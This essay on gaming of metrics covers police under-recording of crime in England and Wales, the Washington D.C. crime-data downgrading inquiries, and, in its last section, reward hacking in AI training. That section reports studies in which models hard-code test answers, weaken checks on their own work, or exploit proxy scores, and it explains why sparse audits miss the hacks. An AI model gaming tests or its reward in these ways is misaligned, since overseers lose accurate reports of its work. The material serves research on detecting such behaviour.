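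In January 2013 an ONS analysis brought the decline to public attention. It found that recorded crime had fallen by 33% in five years, according to a BBC story archived by the website News Sniffer. The fact-checking organisation Full Fact reported in its *Q&A* (2013) that this was twice the fall in similar crimes in the survey since 2006–07. If victims reported a constant share of crimes to the police throughout, the ratio would have fallen by about a fifth over that period. The whole decline from 0.9 to 0.7 is 22%, so most of it seems to have come after 2006–07.

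The decline began at different times for different crimes. The Police Foundation's figures show the ratio for damage to homes and vehicles falling sharply from 2003–04, and the ratio for domestic burglary falling after 2004–05. The ratio for theft from the person was still at its 2002–03 level in 2006–07, and the ratio for violence rose until 2007–08 before it fell.

### Targets and audits

When the new standard took effect in 2002, the government was also setting national targets for reducing crime. Police forces therefore had to record crime more fully while reporting lower totals. HMIC admits that it was itself "a strong promoter of the target culture".

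The Audit Commission, a public spending watchdog, audited police crime records four times between 2003 and 2007. In its 2005 audit, it warned that some forces had pursued their targets to the exclusion of data quality. HMIC thinks ending the audits probably contributed to the "steady degradation" of recording that followed.

In June 2010 the home secretary, Theresa May, abolished the national targets and told the police that their mission was "to cut crime. No more, and no less". If the targets alone had caused the under-recording, it should then have eased, but the ratio fell for at least two more years. This is an imperfect test, because a chief constable told only to cut crime still has a reason to want low figures. The officials who oversee recording in each force also said that some middle managers went on setting their own targets. If the main difficulty in gaming the figures is starting,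 officers who had already learned to leave crimes out had little reason to stop.

The timing of the ratio's fall and later rise fits the changes in auditing better than the changes in targets. Most of the fall came after the audits ended, and the ratio began to rise when scrutiny returned, three years after May had changed the targets. But the ratio for burglary and vandalism began to fall while the Audit Commission was still checking, so the audits had not prevented the decline entirely.

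### The inquiry and the 2014 inspection

The ONS analysis led the UK Statistics Authority, which regulates official figures, to re-examine police data. A witness from the Authority told the Public Administration Select Committee, a group of MPs, that the widening gap between the survey and the police figures was part of the reason. Police Professional's *UKSA Downgrades Police Crime Statistics* reported that the Authority withdrew the "National Statistics" label, its mark of quality, in January 2014 because of growing evidence that the underlying records might not be reliable.

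The committee published its own report that April. It found strong evidence that the police under-recorded crime, particularly rape and other sexual crimes, according to UK Parliament's *Why we can't rely on police recorded crime statistics* (2014). The committee's chair, Bernard Jenkin, blamed poor leadership. According to HMIC's summary, the committee also thought it "incontrovertible" that targets based on recorded crime distort recording.

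By then HMIC was partway through an inspection of all 43 forces, which ran from December 2013 to August 2014. Its auditors sampled reports from the year to October 2013, decided which ones the rules required the police to record as crimes, and checked whether a crime record existed. They estimated that the police had recorded 81% of crimes, give or take two percentage points, and missed more than 800,000 a year. The police had failed to record 33% of violent crimes and 26% of sexual offences. Of 316 reports of rape, 37 had no crime record.

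Police had also cancelled some crimes after recording them, which the rules allow only when new information shows that no crime took place. HMIC judged 664 of 3,246 cancellations wrong, including 220 of the 1,077 for rape. Of the crimes that remained on record, 96% were in the right category. The English and Welsh police mainly left crimes out of the records, whereas critics in New York worried most about downgrading.

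HMIC remarked that its 81% figure matched the survey ratio for 2013–14, but the two measures agree less closely for individual types of crime.

| Type of crime | Lowest survey ratio, 2011–13 | Share recorded in HMIC's audit |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | 0.83 | 67% |
| Burglary (homes only in the survey) | 0.60 | 89% |
| Criminal damage | about 0.6 | 86% |

The two checks disagree about whether police record violence or burglary more completely. Police counts of violence include child victims, whom the survey comparison leaves out, and people seldom tell an interviewer in their own home about domestic violence. Comparison with the survey therefore makes police recording of violence look more complete than it is. The audit probably does the same for burglary, because auditors mostly started from reports that somebody had logged. In one case, a clerk at a police station's front counter refused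 to record a woman's report of a stolen handbag, phone and £40 without the phone's serial number, which the rules do not require. No audit would have found the case if an inspector had not happened to be standing there.

The share of reported crimes that the police failed to record depended heavily on who decided whether to record them. Specialist centres that took reports by telephone and recorded them directly missed only 2%, although they handled simpler cases. When the police logged a call as an incident and usually left the decision to an officer, they missed 19%. They missed 45% of the crimes held on separate computer systems, many of which belonged to units that protect children and vulnerable adults.

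Recording also varied greatly between forces. For crimes first logged as incidents, the share recorded ranged from 60% in Hampshire to 99% in the West Midlands. Nine forces recorded at least 90%, 17 were in the 80s, ten in the 70s and seven below 70%. HMIC warns that the samples are too small to judge a single force, but chance is unlikely to explain a spread this wide. Under the fixed-cost model, most forces should fall into an honest group or a bad one, with few in between, but they do not. However, each force's figure combines the decisions of many officers, so individual officers may still have divided sharply into careful and careless.

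### After inspections resumed

HMIC, now HMICFRS, has inspected crime recording in every force since 2014, usually every three to five years. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales* (2024) reports that the share of crimes recorded rose from 80.5% in 2014 to 92.4% in 2021–22. It reached 94.8% in the year to March 2025, according to The Independent's *Almost 300,000 crimes not recorded by police last year*. The police still missed more than 285,000 crimes that year, and recorded only 51.9% of the crimes that inspectors identified in reports of anti-social behaviour. HMICFRS's *How effectively do police record crime* reports that forces still record violent crime poorly.

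All nine forces that spoke to the Office for Statistics Regulation said the inspections were instrumental in the improvement. Individual forces have also improved after a critical inspection. Hertfordshire's recording rate, for example, rose from 82.6% to 92.6% by the time inspectors returned, according to HMICFRS's *Hertfordshire Constabulary*.

The survey ratio rose above 1 in the year to March 2017 and reached 1.63 in the year to March 2024. Violence accounts for most of the excess, with a ratio of 2.64. The ONS attributes much of this to the survey's methods. Interviewers found 72,000 victims of domestic violence in the year to March 2023, while a confidential questionnaire found about 491,000 victims of domestic abuse involving force. The ONS also limits how many repeat attacks on one victim it counts, to keep its estimates stable from year to year.

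After allowing for these problems and for child victims, the ONS calculates a violence ratio of 0.51 for the year to March 2016 and 1.01 for the year to March 2020. The ratio doubled in four years, whereas the inspectorate's audits show the recorded share of violent crime rising by only about a third, from 67% in 2014 to 90% in 2021. The adjusted survey estimates are very uncertain, which could explain the difference. A rule change may also have contributed. From April 2015 the police had to record crimes reported by professionals such as social workers, and many of those victims would not appear in a household survey.

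Some forces have also begun to record too much. Several people told the Office for Statistics Regulation that forces under pressure to pass inspections took the attitude "better record a crime in case HMICFRS fails us". HMICFRS, the police inspectorate, estimates that several forces over-record in some way. Its accuracy figure is the share of genuine crimes that the police record, so recording things that were not crimes does not lower it. Suppose a force receives 1,000 reports, of which 700 are crimes. If it records 665 of the 700 and nothing else, it scores 95%. If it records all 1,000, it scores 100% but overstates crime by 43%.

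By 2024 the regulator had more confidence in the police figures but had not restored their label. It wanted the Home Office to learn more about how forces check their own data. The survey also lacked the label at the time, because too few households were responding.

### Gaming or honest error

When the ONS published its analysis in 2013, the spokesman on crime statistics for the police chiefs' association said that the quality of recording "remains amongst the best in the world" (ACPO, 2013). The ONS could not choose between five possible explanations for its findings: poorer knowledge of the rules, pressure from targets, the end of independent checks, more informal policing and tighter budgets.

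Tighter budgets are the weakest of these explanations for the whole decline, which began years before the cuts of the 2010s. The police also had fewer crimes to record each year, because victims reported fewer. Workload may still have mattered later, and officers who answered an HMIC questionnaire named it as the second most common pressure, after demands from their managers.

Poor training is a better-supported explanation. HMIC attributed 21% of the missing crimes it analysed to ignorance of the rules, and found that front-line staff in 34 forces had received no basic training in them. It blamed poor supervision in about half the cases. Almost a quarter of all the missing crimes had an inadequate explanation on file, and another 19% had none. Poor training and supervision could easily account for a low level of recording, but they would explain a decline only if either had been getting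 worse.

Officers may also have honestly judged that some reports weren't crimes. The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Crime Statistics* cites 50 years of research finding that what police record depends on how they see their job. Before 2002, police left out four or five of every ten reported crimes, so part of the later decline could be a return to old habits once nobody was checking.

HMIC looked for deliberate manipulation and found little proof. It wrote to 20 people who seemed to have given the MPs' committee first-hand accounts of it. Two replied, and neither supplied evidence. Proof would also be scarce if officers simply failed to write things down. Of the 8,600 police officers and staff who made recording decisions and answered the questionnaire, about a fifth said they had felt pressure in the previous six months not to record a crime, but these respondents chose to take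 part and may not be typical.

Police can game crime figures without anyone lying. In one force, an assistant chief constable emailed all staff that the numbers for crimes such as burglary and robbery were too high, and told them to investigate such reports before recording them. An officer who obeyed could sincerely doubt each victim and still help lower the figures.

The direction of the errors is the best evidence that incentives affected crime recording. If officers were only confused, they should have recorded too many crimes about as often as too few, unless not recording a crime was simply easier. In 2014 HMIC found many missing crimes and little over-recording. Ten years later, when forces could fail an inspection for missing crimes but not for extra ones, several were recording too many.

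## Washington, D.C., crime figures, 2013–2026

In England and Wales, most of the decline in crime recording came after outside audits ended. Washington's police department closed its own review unit in about 2013. Pamela Smith, who became chief in July 2023, put far more pressure on district commanders. Because these changes came about ten years apart, their effects should be easier to separate than in Kentucky, where a new test and new rewards were introduced together.

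The Metropolitan Police Department publishes a daily count of only nine kinds of offence: homicide, sex abuse, assault with a dangerous weapon, robbery, burglary, car theft, theft from cars, other theft, and arson. If a man leaves a shop with $40 of razors he hasn't paid for, the count rises by one if the officer records it as theft, but not if she records it as "taking property without right", a lesser offence.

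Officers can remove other crimes in the same way. *Leadership Breakdown* (2025), a report by the House Oversight Committee's Republican majority, quotes a commander on the kind of report that looked suspicious. A resident had come home to an open door and a missing television, and the officer had recorded an unlawful entry and a theft instead of a burglary. The theft might still be counted under "other theft", but the city would have one burglary fewer. Officers gained a third way to keep crimes out of the count in 2024, when the city council created several new offences, according to WTOP's *DC police chief accused of manipulating crime data*. One of them, endangerment with a firearm, covers reckless shots that hit nobody, and the daily count leaves it out but includes assault with a dangerous weapon.

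### The Staff Review Unit

From 2002 the department adopted parts of New York's CompStat system. At that time it also had a Staff Review Unit, described in the D.C. Office of the Inspector General's *The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (2026). The unit's civilians and limited-duty officers compared the offence listed on each report with the officer's written account of the incident, and could send the report back for correction. From 2003 one of them made the final decision in any dispute. They worked outside the patrol districts, so they had nothing to gain from a low count.

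The department disbanded the unit around 2013, while moving to a new computer system, and never replaced it. The few remaining reviewers mostly checked the data the department sent to the FBI. District commanders and their supervisors were responsible for checking the public count, and they were also held accountable for it.

Later computer systems did not help. Authorised users could change the offence on an approved report without a second approval, and the system did not notify the officer who wrote it. The system logged the changes, but no unit routinely read the log. Inspectors reviewed 107 reports that supervisors had rejected between 2021 and 2025 and found that 66 lacked a proper account or other required information. The sample is a poor guide to overall accuracy because it includes only rejected reports.

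The inspectors also described a supervisor who in August 2025 told a dispatcher to log three calls under one number, believing they were about the same event. The calls were about three separate burglaries, and the department recorded them correctly only because the dispatcher asked about it. Staff said such mistakes were uncommon, but without a review unit they probably could not tell how often they happened.

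The unit closed as crime was getting worse. Michigan Public (2025), citing FBI data, reports that Washington's homicide rate had been climbing since 2012, when it was at a 50-year low.

### The Fourth District's theft problem

The earliest dated evidence of the loophole comes from court records described by the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site. A senior officer in the Fourth District testified that in April 2018 he had asked a captain to solve the theft problem, which was driving up the district's statistics. The captain and a lieutenant suggested recording some thefts and shoplifting as taking property without right. The lieutenant acknowledged that they chose this offence because the daily report left it out. On 12 March 2019 another captain asked his officers by email to reclassify minor thefts, and this became the district's normal procedure.

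An officer complained to internal affairs, which opened an investigation in 2019. According to Legal Insurrection, a commentary site that covered the same records, officers interviewed in that investigation corroborated the claim that the department had a policy of downgrading. Both sites were sympathetic to the allegations, but their accounts rest on sworn testimony and a dated email, which are better evidence of timing than people's memories of the general atmosphere.

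So at least one district was using the loophole more than four years before Smith took over. Its officers seem to have found it without extreme pressure. A captain who had attended crime briefings under the two previous chiefs told internal investigators in 2026 that the briefings were constructive under both, according to The Washington Times (2026).

### Briefings under Pamela Smith

Commanders told the House Oversight Committee that Smith held five crime briefings a week, two in person and three by video, while earlier chiefs had held one. Commanders whose public figures had risen expected to be berated in front of their colleagues. One who had to explain 13 robberies in about a day was called up first and afterwards felt like protesting, "I swear I did not commit them". Others described colleagues who lost their posts soon after displeasing her. An assistant chief known for speaking up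 moved to the information technology bureau the day after a long private meeting with Smith.

Smith also changed how officers classified crimes. Commanders had to tell their superiors about any offence that would enter the public count before anyone entered it in the records system, and the superiors had to tell her. Previously, senior officers had usually become involved only after certain violent crimes or when somebody had made a mistake. After a shooting in which nobody was hit, one commander reported an assault with a dangerous weapon. A superior replied that an executive assistant chief had decided it was endangerment with a firearm. That may have been the right label, since the choice between the two depends on whether the gunman was aiming at anyone, but the senior officer who chose it hadn't been there.

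Another commander recalled Smith saying that she would rather an officer made something up than had no answer. She was talking about a school fight she hadn't been told about. Her remark was very different from an order to falsify crime figures.

### Four inquiries

In May 2025 the department put Michael Pulliam, who commanded the Third District, on paid leave over claims that he had altered crime data, according to Axios' *Trump allegation that D.C. faked crime data spurs Justice Department probe* (2025). The police union made the allegations public the same month, and Pulliam later sued the department for retaliation, according to Fox 5 DC's *House Oversight Committee report raises allegations about MPD crime data*. In August, when President Trump took temporary control of the city's police, he claimed that the crime figures were faked. Federal prosecutors and the House Oversight Committee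 then opened inquiries, which were tied from the start to the dispute over whether he was right.

Fox News reported that the prosecutors reviewed nearly 6,000 reports and interviewed more than 50 witnesses, and that the U.S. Attorney, Jeanine Pirro, announced their findings in December 2025. She said that "a significant number of reports had been misclassified", which made crime look lower than it was, but that this was not a crime. Nobody has faced criminal charges.

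The House majority published its report on 14 December, six days after Smith announced that she would resign. The report is based on interviews with eight commanders. It concludes that Smith pressured them to lower the figures and that commanders were told many times to classify crimes as lesser offences. It does not estimate how many crimes the daily count missed.

Five days later the House Oversight Committee's Democrats replied with *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* (2025), in which the same eight commanders agree that crime had fallen a good deal since 2023. Several called the daily count accurate, and some denied feeling any pressure to downgrade. Commanders also had a reason to want full figures, because the chief moved officers to the districts that seemed to need them. The Democrats noted that a leaked draft of the prosecutors' findings identified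 only ten aggravated assaults that should have been assaults with a dangerous weapon, and six errors involving endangerment with a firearm, none of which belonged in the public assault count.

The evidence in the two reports conflicts less than their conclusions do. The commander who described burglaries recorded as unlawful entry also told the committee that hiding crime would mean fewer officers for the district. Another, who complained of constant pressure to use the uncounted offences, said that crime really was down from 2023 and that "I've lived that". The majority did not publish the full transcripts, so readers can't tell how either side chose its quotations. The Democrats' figures from the leaked draft answer the majority's claims about shootings well, but they do not cover thefts, which turned out to matter more.

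The department's internal affairs report, which runs to 554 pages, came next. In May 2026 the interim chief, Jeffery Carroll, put 13 officers on leave pending dismissal, though some were already on leave for other reasons, according to Lybrand, in *13 DC police officers placed on leave following probe*. The department has not released the report, but The Washington Times published many of its findings, which linked 19 officers to misconduct:

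- One captain downgraded 360 theft reports to taking property without right. He admitted labelling crimes as less serious than they were and blamed "extreme pressure and maltreatment" at the briefings.
- Pulliam reclassified 157 offences. He said that he did so to make the records accurate.
- The Second District, which includes the White House, used taking property without right far more than its share, and the Fifth District was close behind.
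- The Seventh District, one of the city's more violent areas, frequently misclassified burglaries and assaults with a dangerous weapon. A lieutenant said everyone knew that it was "cooking the books".

Investigators concluded that Smith's treatment of her staff had done real harm but did not find that she had ordered anyone to misclassify a crime, according to NOTUS's *Inspection Finds 'Systemic Breakdown' in D.C Police's Crime Reporting*. Smith did not speak to the investigators. She has always denied manipulating figures, and said in her farewell speech that she would never "compromise my integrity for a few crime numbers".

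The witnesses against Smith had reasons to exaggerate. Officers who face dismissal for altering records gain from blaming a chief who has left, much as Ryazan's officials blamed a colleague already in disgrace. This objection applies less to the House interviews, because the commanders spoke in October and November 2025, when Smith was still in charge and could have transferred them.

The mayor, Muriel Bowser, had meanwhile asked the city's Inspector General to look into the allegations. His office studied the department's controls rather than repeat the other investigations. Its report of 28 July 2026 describes a "prolonged, systemic breakdown" between 2015 and 2025. The office did not test whether the figures published in those years were accurate. Newsday (2026) correctly summarised the report as finding no sign of fraud or intent, but that is reassuring only if the inspectors were looking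 for them. Some interviewees said that supervisors had influenced classifications to fit the crime trends they wanted.

By then two of the 13 officers had left the department and 11 were still on leave. NOTUS expected the disciplinary proceedings to take a long time, and no outcome seems to have been announced since.

### How much crime fell

Homicides have fallen every year since 2023. They are very hard to downgrade, because there is a body and other agencies examine it. The department counted 126 in 2025, compared with 210 by some point in the autumn of 2023. The claim that crime was getting worse in the summer of 2025 was almost certainly false.

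But homicides are a tiny part of the count, and their fall cannot show that officers recorded thefts honestly. Comparing the other categories before and after the scandal is more informative. The table uses the Metropolitan Police Department's *2024 Year-to-Date Crime Comparison* (2024) and *2026 Year-to-Date Crime Comparison* (2026), each of which compares part of one year with the same part of the year before.

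| Offence | 2023 to 2024 | 2025 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Homicide | −34% | −28% |
| Car theft | −31% | −43% |
| Theft from cars | −17% | −26% |
| Robbery | −39% | −3% |
| Other theft | −3% | −3% |
| Burglary | −11% | +9% |
| Assault with a dangerous weapon | −26% | +41% |

Every category of crime fell in 2024. In 2026 homicide and car crime kept falling, while burglary and assault with a dangerous weapon, the two offences that the Seventh District had misclassified, rose. This is roughly the pattern to expect if officers stopped downgrading offences once investigators were reading their reports.

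Recorded assaults rose from 733 to 1,037. If the true number had not changed, the department missed about 29% of these assaults in 2025. That is hard to reconcile with the ten errors in the prosecutors' draft, so at least part of the rise probably has another cause. Assaults may really have increased. Officers may also have begun to record doubtful cases as serious ones, as some English forces did when inspectors were watching. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Crime in Washington, DC* (2026) reports that aggravated assault rose 45% in the first half of 2026, but gun assaults rose only 13%. Aggravated assault was still lower than in the first half of 2019.

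Thefts show no jump, although the best-documented downgrading was of thefts. The number downgraded may be too small to show in the totals. Police counted 9,443 other thefts in part of 2023 and 9,152 in the same part of 2024. The press accounts do not say when the captain downgraded his 360 reports, but if they had all belonged in the 2024 figure, it would have been 9,512, and a 3% fall would have become a rise of just under 1%. A single captain could therefore have reversed the city's theft trend by changing the total by about 4%.

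Commanders also had the most reason to undercount theft. Robberies fell by 39% in 2024 and car thefts by 31%, so they did not need to hide any of those to satisfy the chief. Other thefts hardly changed, and recording some of them as "taking property without right" was an easy way to lower the count.

### Weak controls and strong pressure

One explanation of the scandal is that the department's controls weakened over a decade, making its figures less and less reliable. Another is that officers began to cheat when Smith arrived. The fixed-cost model suggests a third, that the loophole already existed but went mostly unused until the pressure rose.

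Let k be 1, so that gaming is worthwhile when b²/2 exceeds the fixed cost F. Suppose that F was 8 while the Staff Review Unit existed, because a report could be sent back, and 2 after the unit closed, and that the incentive b was 1.5 under earlier chiefs and 3 under Smith. The most an officer can gain from gaming, before subtracting F, is then about 1.1 under the earlier chiefs and 4.5 under Smith.

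| | Earlier chiefs (b = 1.5) | Smith (b = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| With the review unit (F = 8) | no gaming | no gaming |
| Without it (F = 2) | no gaming | gaming of 3 |

In this example, closing the unit changes nothing for ten years. A harsh chief would not have mattered either if the unit had still existed. An auditor who compared the 2012 and 2014 figures would have wrongly concluded that the unit was a waste of money.

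Real districts differ, and an officer with few scruples might have a fixed cost of only 1 once the unit was gone. He would start gaming under the earlier chiefs, as the Fourth District did in 2018. Colleagues who started later would not need to invent the method, because someone had already described it in an email.

This mixed explanation best fits the evidence so far. The department had gone five years without a review unit before the first documented case, which involved one district. By 2026 investigators had found altered reports in all seven districts. But they had examined the later years much more closely, and nearly all the evidence of a change in 2023 is testimony.

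Counts of the lesser offences would settle much of this. For each district and month since about 2010, one could calculate reports of taking property without right as a share of those reports and ordinary thefts combined. If weak controls were enough, the share should climb in several districts in the years after 2013. If Smith's pressure was the main cause, it should stay fairly flat until the middle of 2023 and then jump. If the mixed explanation is right, it should jump early in the Fourth District and later elsewhere. Thefts are a better test than shootings because endangerment with a firearm is a new offence, so its count would have risen from zero even if officers used it honestly.

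No public series seems to include the offences that matter here, because the city's open data covers the same nine categories as the daily count. The FBI's figures could serve as a partial substitute. Since August 2021 the department has sent the FBI every offence in an incident, sorted by federal definitions, and its remaining reviewers were checking this data. If a gap between the city's and the FBI's theft totals opened in late 2023, that would suggest a sudden change. The Democrats say that both sources show crime falling after 2023, but that doesn't show whether such a gap opened. The FBI series also starts too late to test what happened after 2013, and the two systems count differently. For 2025 the FBI counted 116 homicides, ten fewer than the city, and the D.C. Office of the Inspector General considers both totals correct.

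The department has accepted all five of the Inspector General's recommendations. It restricted who could edit records in April 2026, and expected its first new reviewers to begin checking reports in August and the new office to be fully working by the new year. But it refused one part of the plan, a regular comparison of emergency calls with the crime reports that followed, because call-takers don't know the criminal code and their first description of an incident often changes. The inspectors replied that they wanted to find calls that never became reports, as nearly happened with two of the three burglaries in August 2025, and did not want to treat changed descriptions as errors.

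## AI systems that learn to exploit a score

Investigators in Washington had to infer from emails and testimony when officers began to misuse a minor offence. A researcher training an AI system can store every attempt and its score, and can repeat the training from the same starting point. She can therefore watch gaming start and spread, which is rarely possible in a school or a police force.

Most of this research concerns language models, programs that write text or computer code piece by piece according to learned probabilities. Developers first train a model to imitate a large collection of text. Many then use reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The model attempts a task many times, and a program or a second model scores each attempt. The training software then adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones slightly more likely. One round of attempts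 and adjustment is called a step. The model's policy is how likely it currently is to do each thing in each situation.

Suppose a model is trained to write a program that sorts any list of numbers, and its score is the share of ten tests that the program passes. A correct program passes all ten, but so does a program that merely contains the ten answers and cannot sort anything else. Both earn the same reward, so training makes both more likely, and the model may learn to write the useless one if it is easier to write. This is reward hacking, in which an AI system games the score it is trained or tested on. A model earns no reward on tests it takes after training, but *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models, treats cheating on such tests as evidence that the model learned to cheat during training.

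### Two experiments from 2022

No program can compute how good an essay is, so developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and use its predictions as the score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a language model can be optimised for such a score before its answers get worse. Because human judgements are expensive, they replaced the human judges with a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and called its output the gold score. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. Then they optimised a language model to score well on a small reward model, and checked the results against the gold score, which the language model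 was not rewarded for raising.

One method of optimising was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n, is simpler: the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks its favourite. A larger n means more pressure on the score. Gao and colleagues measured how far the chosen answers had moved from the model's original ones with a standard statistical distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and called its square root d. For best-of-n, the gold score followed the formula

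d(α − βd),

where α is how fast quality improves at first and β is how fast the improvement wears off. For reinforcement learning the formula was d(α − β log d). With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n gives these results.

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance moved (d) | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 2 | 1 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

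Picking from 22,000 answers is no better than picking from six, and picking from 24 million gives no gain at all. The reward model's own score rises throughout the table. Proxy collapse comes at d = 2, but nothing abrupt happens there, and the gain from each extra unit of d shrinks from the start.

Because the curve is smooth, it can be predicted. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000. More training data for the reward model gave better answers and less decline. Below about 2,000 comparisons, however, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best quality at almost the same distance, although Gao and colleagues had expected the larger one to exploit the reward model faster.

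Some of the shortfall came from chance rather than exploitation of the score. If a score is quality plus random error, picking the highest score selects partly for lucky errors, much as the top pupil in one exam is likely to do a little worse in the next. Gao and colleagues showed that well-behaved errors would slow the improvement but never reverse it, so the decline needs another explanation.

Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted their results too, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the evidence for the exact shape of the curve is weaker than the evidence for a rise and fall. The study used GPT-4's judgments of the answers as its measure of true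 quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls Gao and colleagues' work its closest empirical predecessor, but notes that they found no explicit law for how the curve changes with the amount of preference data.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reports sudden failures. Pan and colleagues used four simulations: motorway traffic, an epidemic, a video game and insulin doses for a diabetic patient. They wrote nine flawed scores for these, each paired with a true reward that the agents never trained on, and trained agents of different sizes, with parameter counts that varied between a hundredfold and ten-thousandfold. Larger agents usually got higher scores, but in five of the nine cases they did worse on the true reward. In four of those five, the true reward fell sharply at a particular size, which Pan and colleagues call a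 phase transition.

In one traffic simulation, an AI-controlled car has to join a motorway from a slip road. The designers wanted short journeys, but they scored the AI on the average speed of all the cars. Small agents merged and slowed the other drivers slightly, whereas larger agents stopped the car on the slip road and left it there. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 cars are travelling at 30 metres a second. If a merging car slows everybody to 28, the average is 28. If it stops on the slip road instead, the others keep their speed and the average over all 21 cars is 28.6, even though the stopped car never finishes its journey.

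Two of the five failures depend on a debatable choice of goal. In the epidemic simulation, the larger agent imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because the true reward included political cost, and early restrictions may be unpopular. In the diabetes simulation, larger agents reduced the patient's risk but used more insulin, which was a failure only for a patient who cared most about cost. The agents' behavior in the traffic failures is much harder to defend, and those failures account for three of the four phase transitions.

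"Sudden" in this experiment means a large response to a small change in the agent's size. Each size was a separately trained agent, so the experiment did not track one agent changing over time. The usual test of a measure, whether it correlates with the true goal, would not have given much warning. In most cases the score and the true reward were still positively correlated across a given agent's attempts, even after training. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents by comparing their choices with those of a trusted smaller agent. Each of their three detectors did about as well as guessing, or worse, on at least one of five tasks.

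The two experiments differ in how an agent could raise its score. A written answer can become slightly longer, more flattering or less accurate. Gao and colleagues also averaged over many prompts, which would hide a jump on any one of them. In the traffic experiment, a car either merges or doesn't. In the fixed-cost model's terms, the larger traffic agents could use a loophole that smaller agents had not found or could not exploit.

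### Steady pressure and a late jump

Gaming might seem to appear suddenly in the middle of a single training run, even when nobody has changed the score. The arithmetic of probabilities alone can explain this, though neither experiment does.

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Language models turn internal scores of this kind into probabilities, so it is reasonable to picture training as raising or lowering the log-odds. Suppose a model uses a certain hack in 0.01% of attempts and each training step raises the hack's log-odds by 0.01. The odds then compound at about 1% per step. Raising the hack's rate from 0.01% to 1% multiplies the odds by about 100, which takes about 460 steps. Raising it from 1% to 50% multiplies the odds by about 100 again, so it takes about another 460.

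An auditor reads 100 randomly chosen attempts every 200 steps.

| Step | Share of attempts that are hacks | Hacks expected in 100 attempts | Hacks expected in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0 | 1 |
| 200 | 0.07% | 0 | 7 |
| 400 | 0.5% | 0 or 1 | 54 |
| 600 | 3.9% | 4 | 390 |
| 800 | 23% | 23 | 2,300 |
| 1,000 | 69% | 69 | 6,900 |
| 1,200 | 94% | 94 | 9,400 |

She has a slightly better than even chance of finding no hacks in her first three checks. At step 600 she finds about four, and by step 1,000 most of the model's work is fake. Nothing went wrong around step 600. The training pressure toward the hack is the same at every step, but it raises the hack's share 2,500 times as fast near 50% as it did at the start. But she would naturally report that the model did the work properly for 400 steps and then suddenly failed, and she would look for a cause around step 600.

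An auditor who checked 10,000 attempts at each of steps 0, 200 and 400 would see one hack, then about seven, then about 54. The odds of a hack multiply by roughly seven every 200 steps, so by step 400 she could forecast that hacks would make up half of all attempts around step 900. The same run therefore looks sudden or gradual depending on how many attempts she reads and whether she plots percentages or log-odds.

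### How reward hacking starts in training

*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), published by Prime Intellect, a company that sells services for training AI models, describes a version of this experiment. The company's researchers asked a small language model to write stories about an ancient forest and rewarded it for using one particular word. They used a different word in each run and never told the model about it. The table's last column is calculated from the other two.

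| Secretly rewarded word | Share of stories with the word at the start | Steps until half of them had it | Average rise in log-odds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 0.22 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 0.23 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 0.12 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 0.13 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 0.06 |

A steady rise in log-odds fits the two more common words well. The rarer words started more slowly, probably because training can reinforce only what appears. With 128 stories per step, "Tuesday" would at first have appeared only about once every five steps. A rare hack may therefore go unnoticed for even longer than in the worked example and then grow just as fast. The starting shares are very uncertain, though. They exactly match 1, 2, 3, 10 and 50 appearances in 640 stories, so the figure for "Tuesday" may be based on a single story.

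In other runs the hidden word was "silver" and the model also had an official task, which was to write a short text that followed up to nine rules. Once "silver" began to spread, it went from almost none of the answers to about half in roughly 20 steps. When this happened depended on the official task. If the model had to follow every rule to earn any reward, it almost never succeeded, and the hack reached half of the answers by step 38. With only the easiest rule, the model always succeeded, and the hack reached half by step 47. With seven rules and partial credit, the model could keep earning a little more by improving at the task, and the hack took until step 77. Prime Intellect concludes that hacking takes over when the model can learn nothing more from the official task or cannot do it. Ryazan's officials were in the latter situation, because they could not meet their meat target.

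These runs used a model with a billion parameters, and the published results give one figure for each setting, so a gap of ten steps between two settings could be due to chance. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) ran a much larger experiment, with 325 training runs, and found in *SimHack* that chance matters a good deal in such experiments. They trained two models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, on programming problems that contained a known loophole. In some runs a model could weaken the check on its own work, and in others it could write code that handled only the examples in the question. A hack received the same reward as an honest solution.

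For each run, Deng and colleagues recorded the first step at which at least half of the attempts were hacks. They call this step the onset, although hacking has already been spreading for some time by then. They ran each of eight training set-ups ten times. When they used five of the ten runs to predict the typical onset of the other five, the prediction was off by 24% on average, even though the model, problems and rewards were identical within each set-up.

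They also found that a model that hacked more before training did not necessarily reach the halfway point sooner. This seems to contradict the forest stories, but Prime Intellect changed only the word, while Deng and colleagues compared different models and training set-ups. How common a hack is at the start probably matters when everything else is equal, but is a poor guide otherwise. Models reached the halfway point sooner when they had more attempts per problem. They also reached it sooner when training started with the easy problems, perhaps because honest solutions were scarce later, when the hack was already established.

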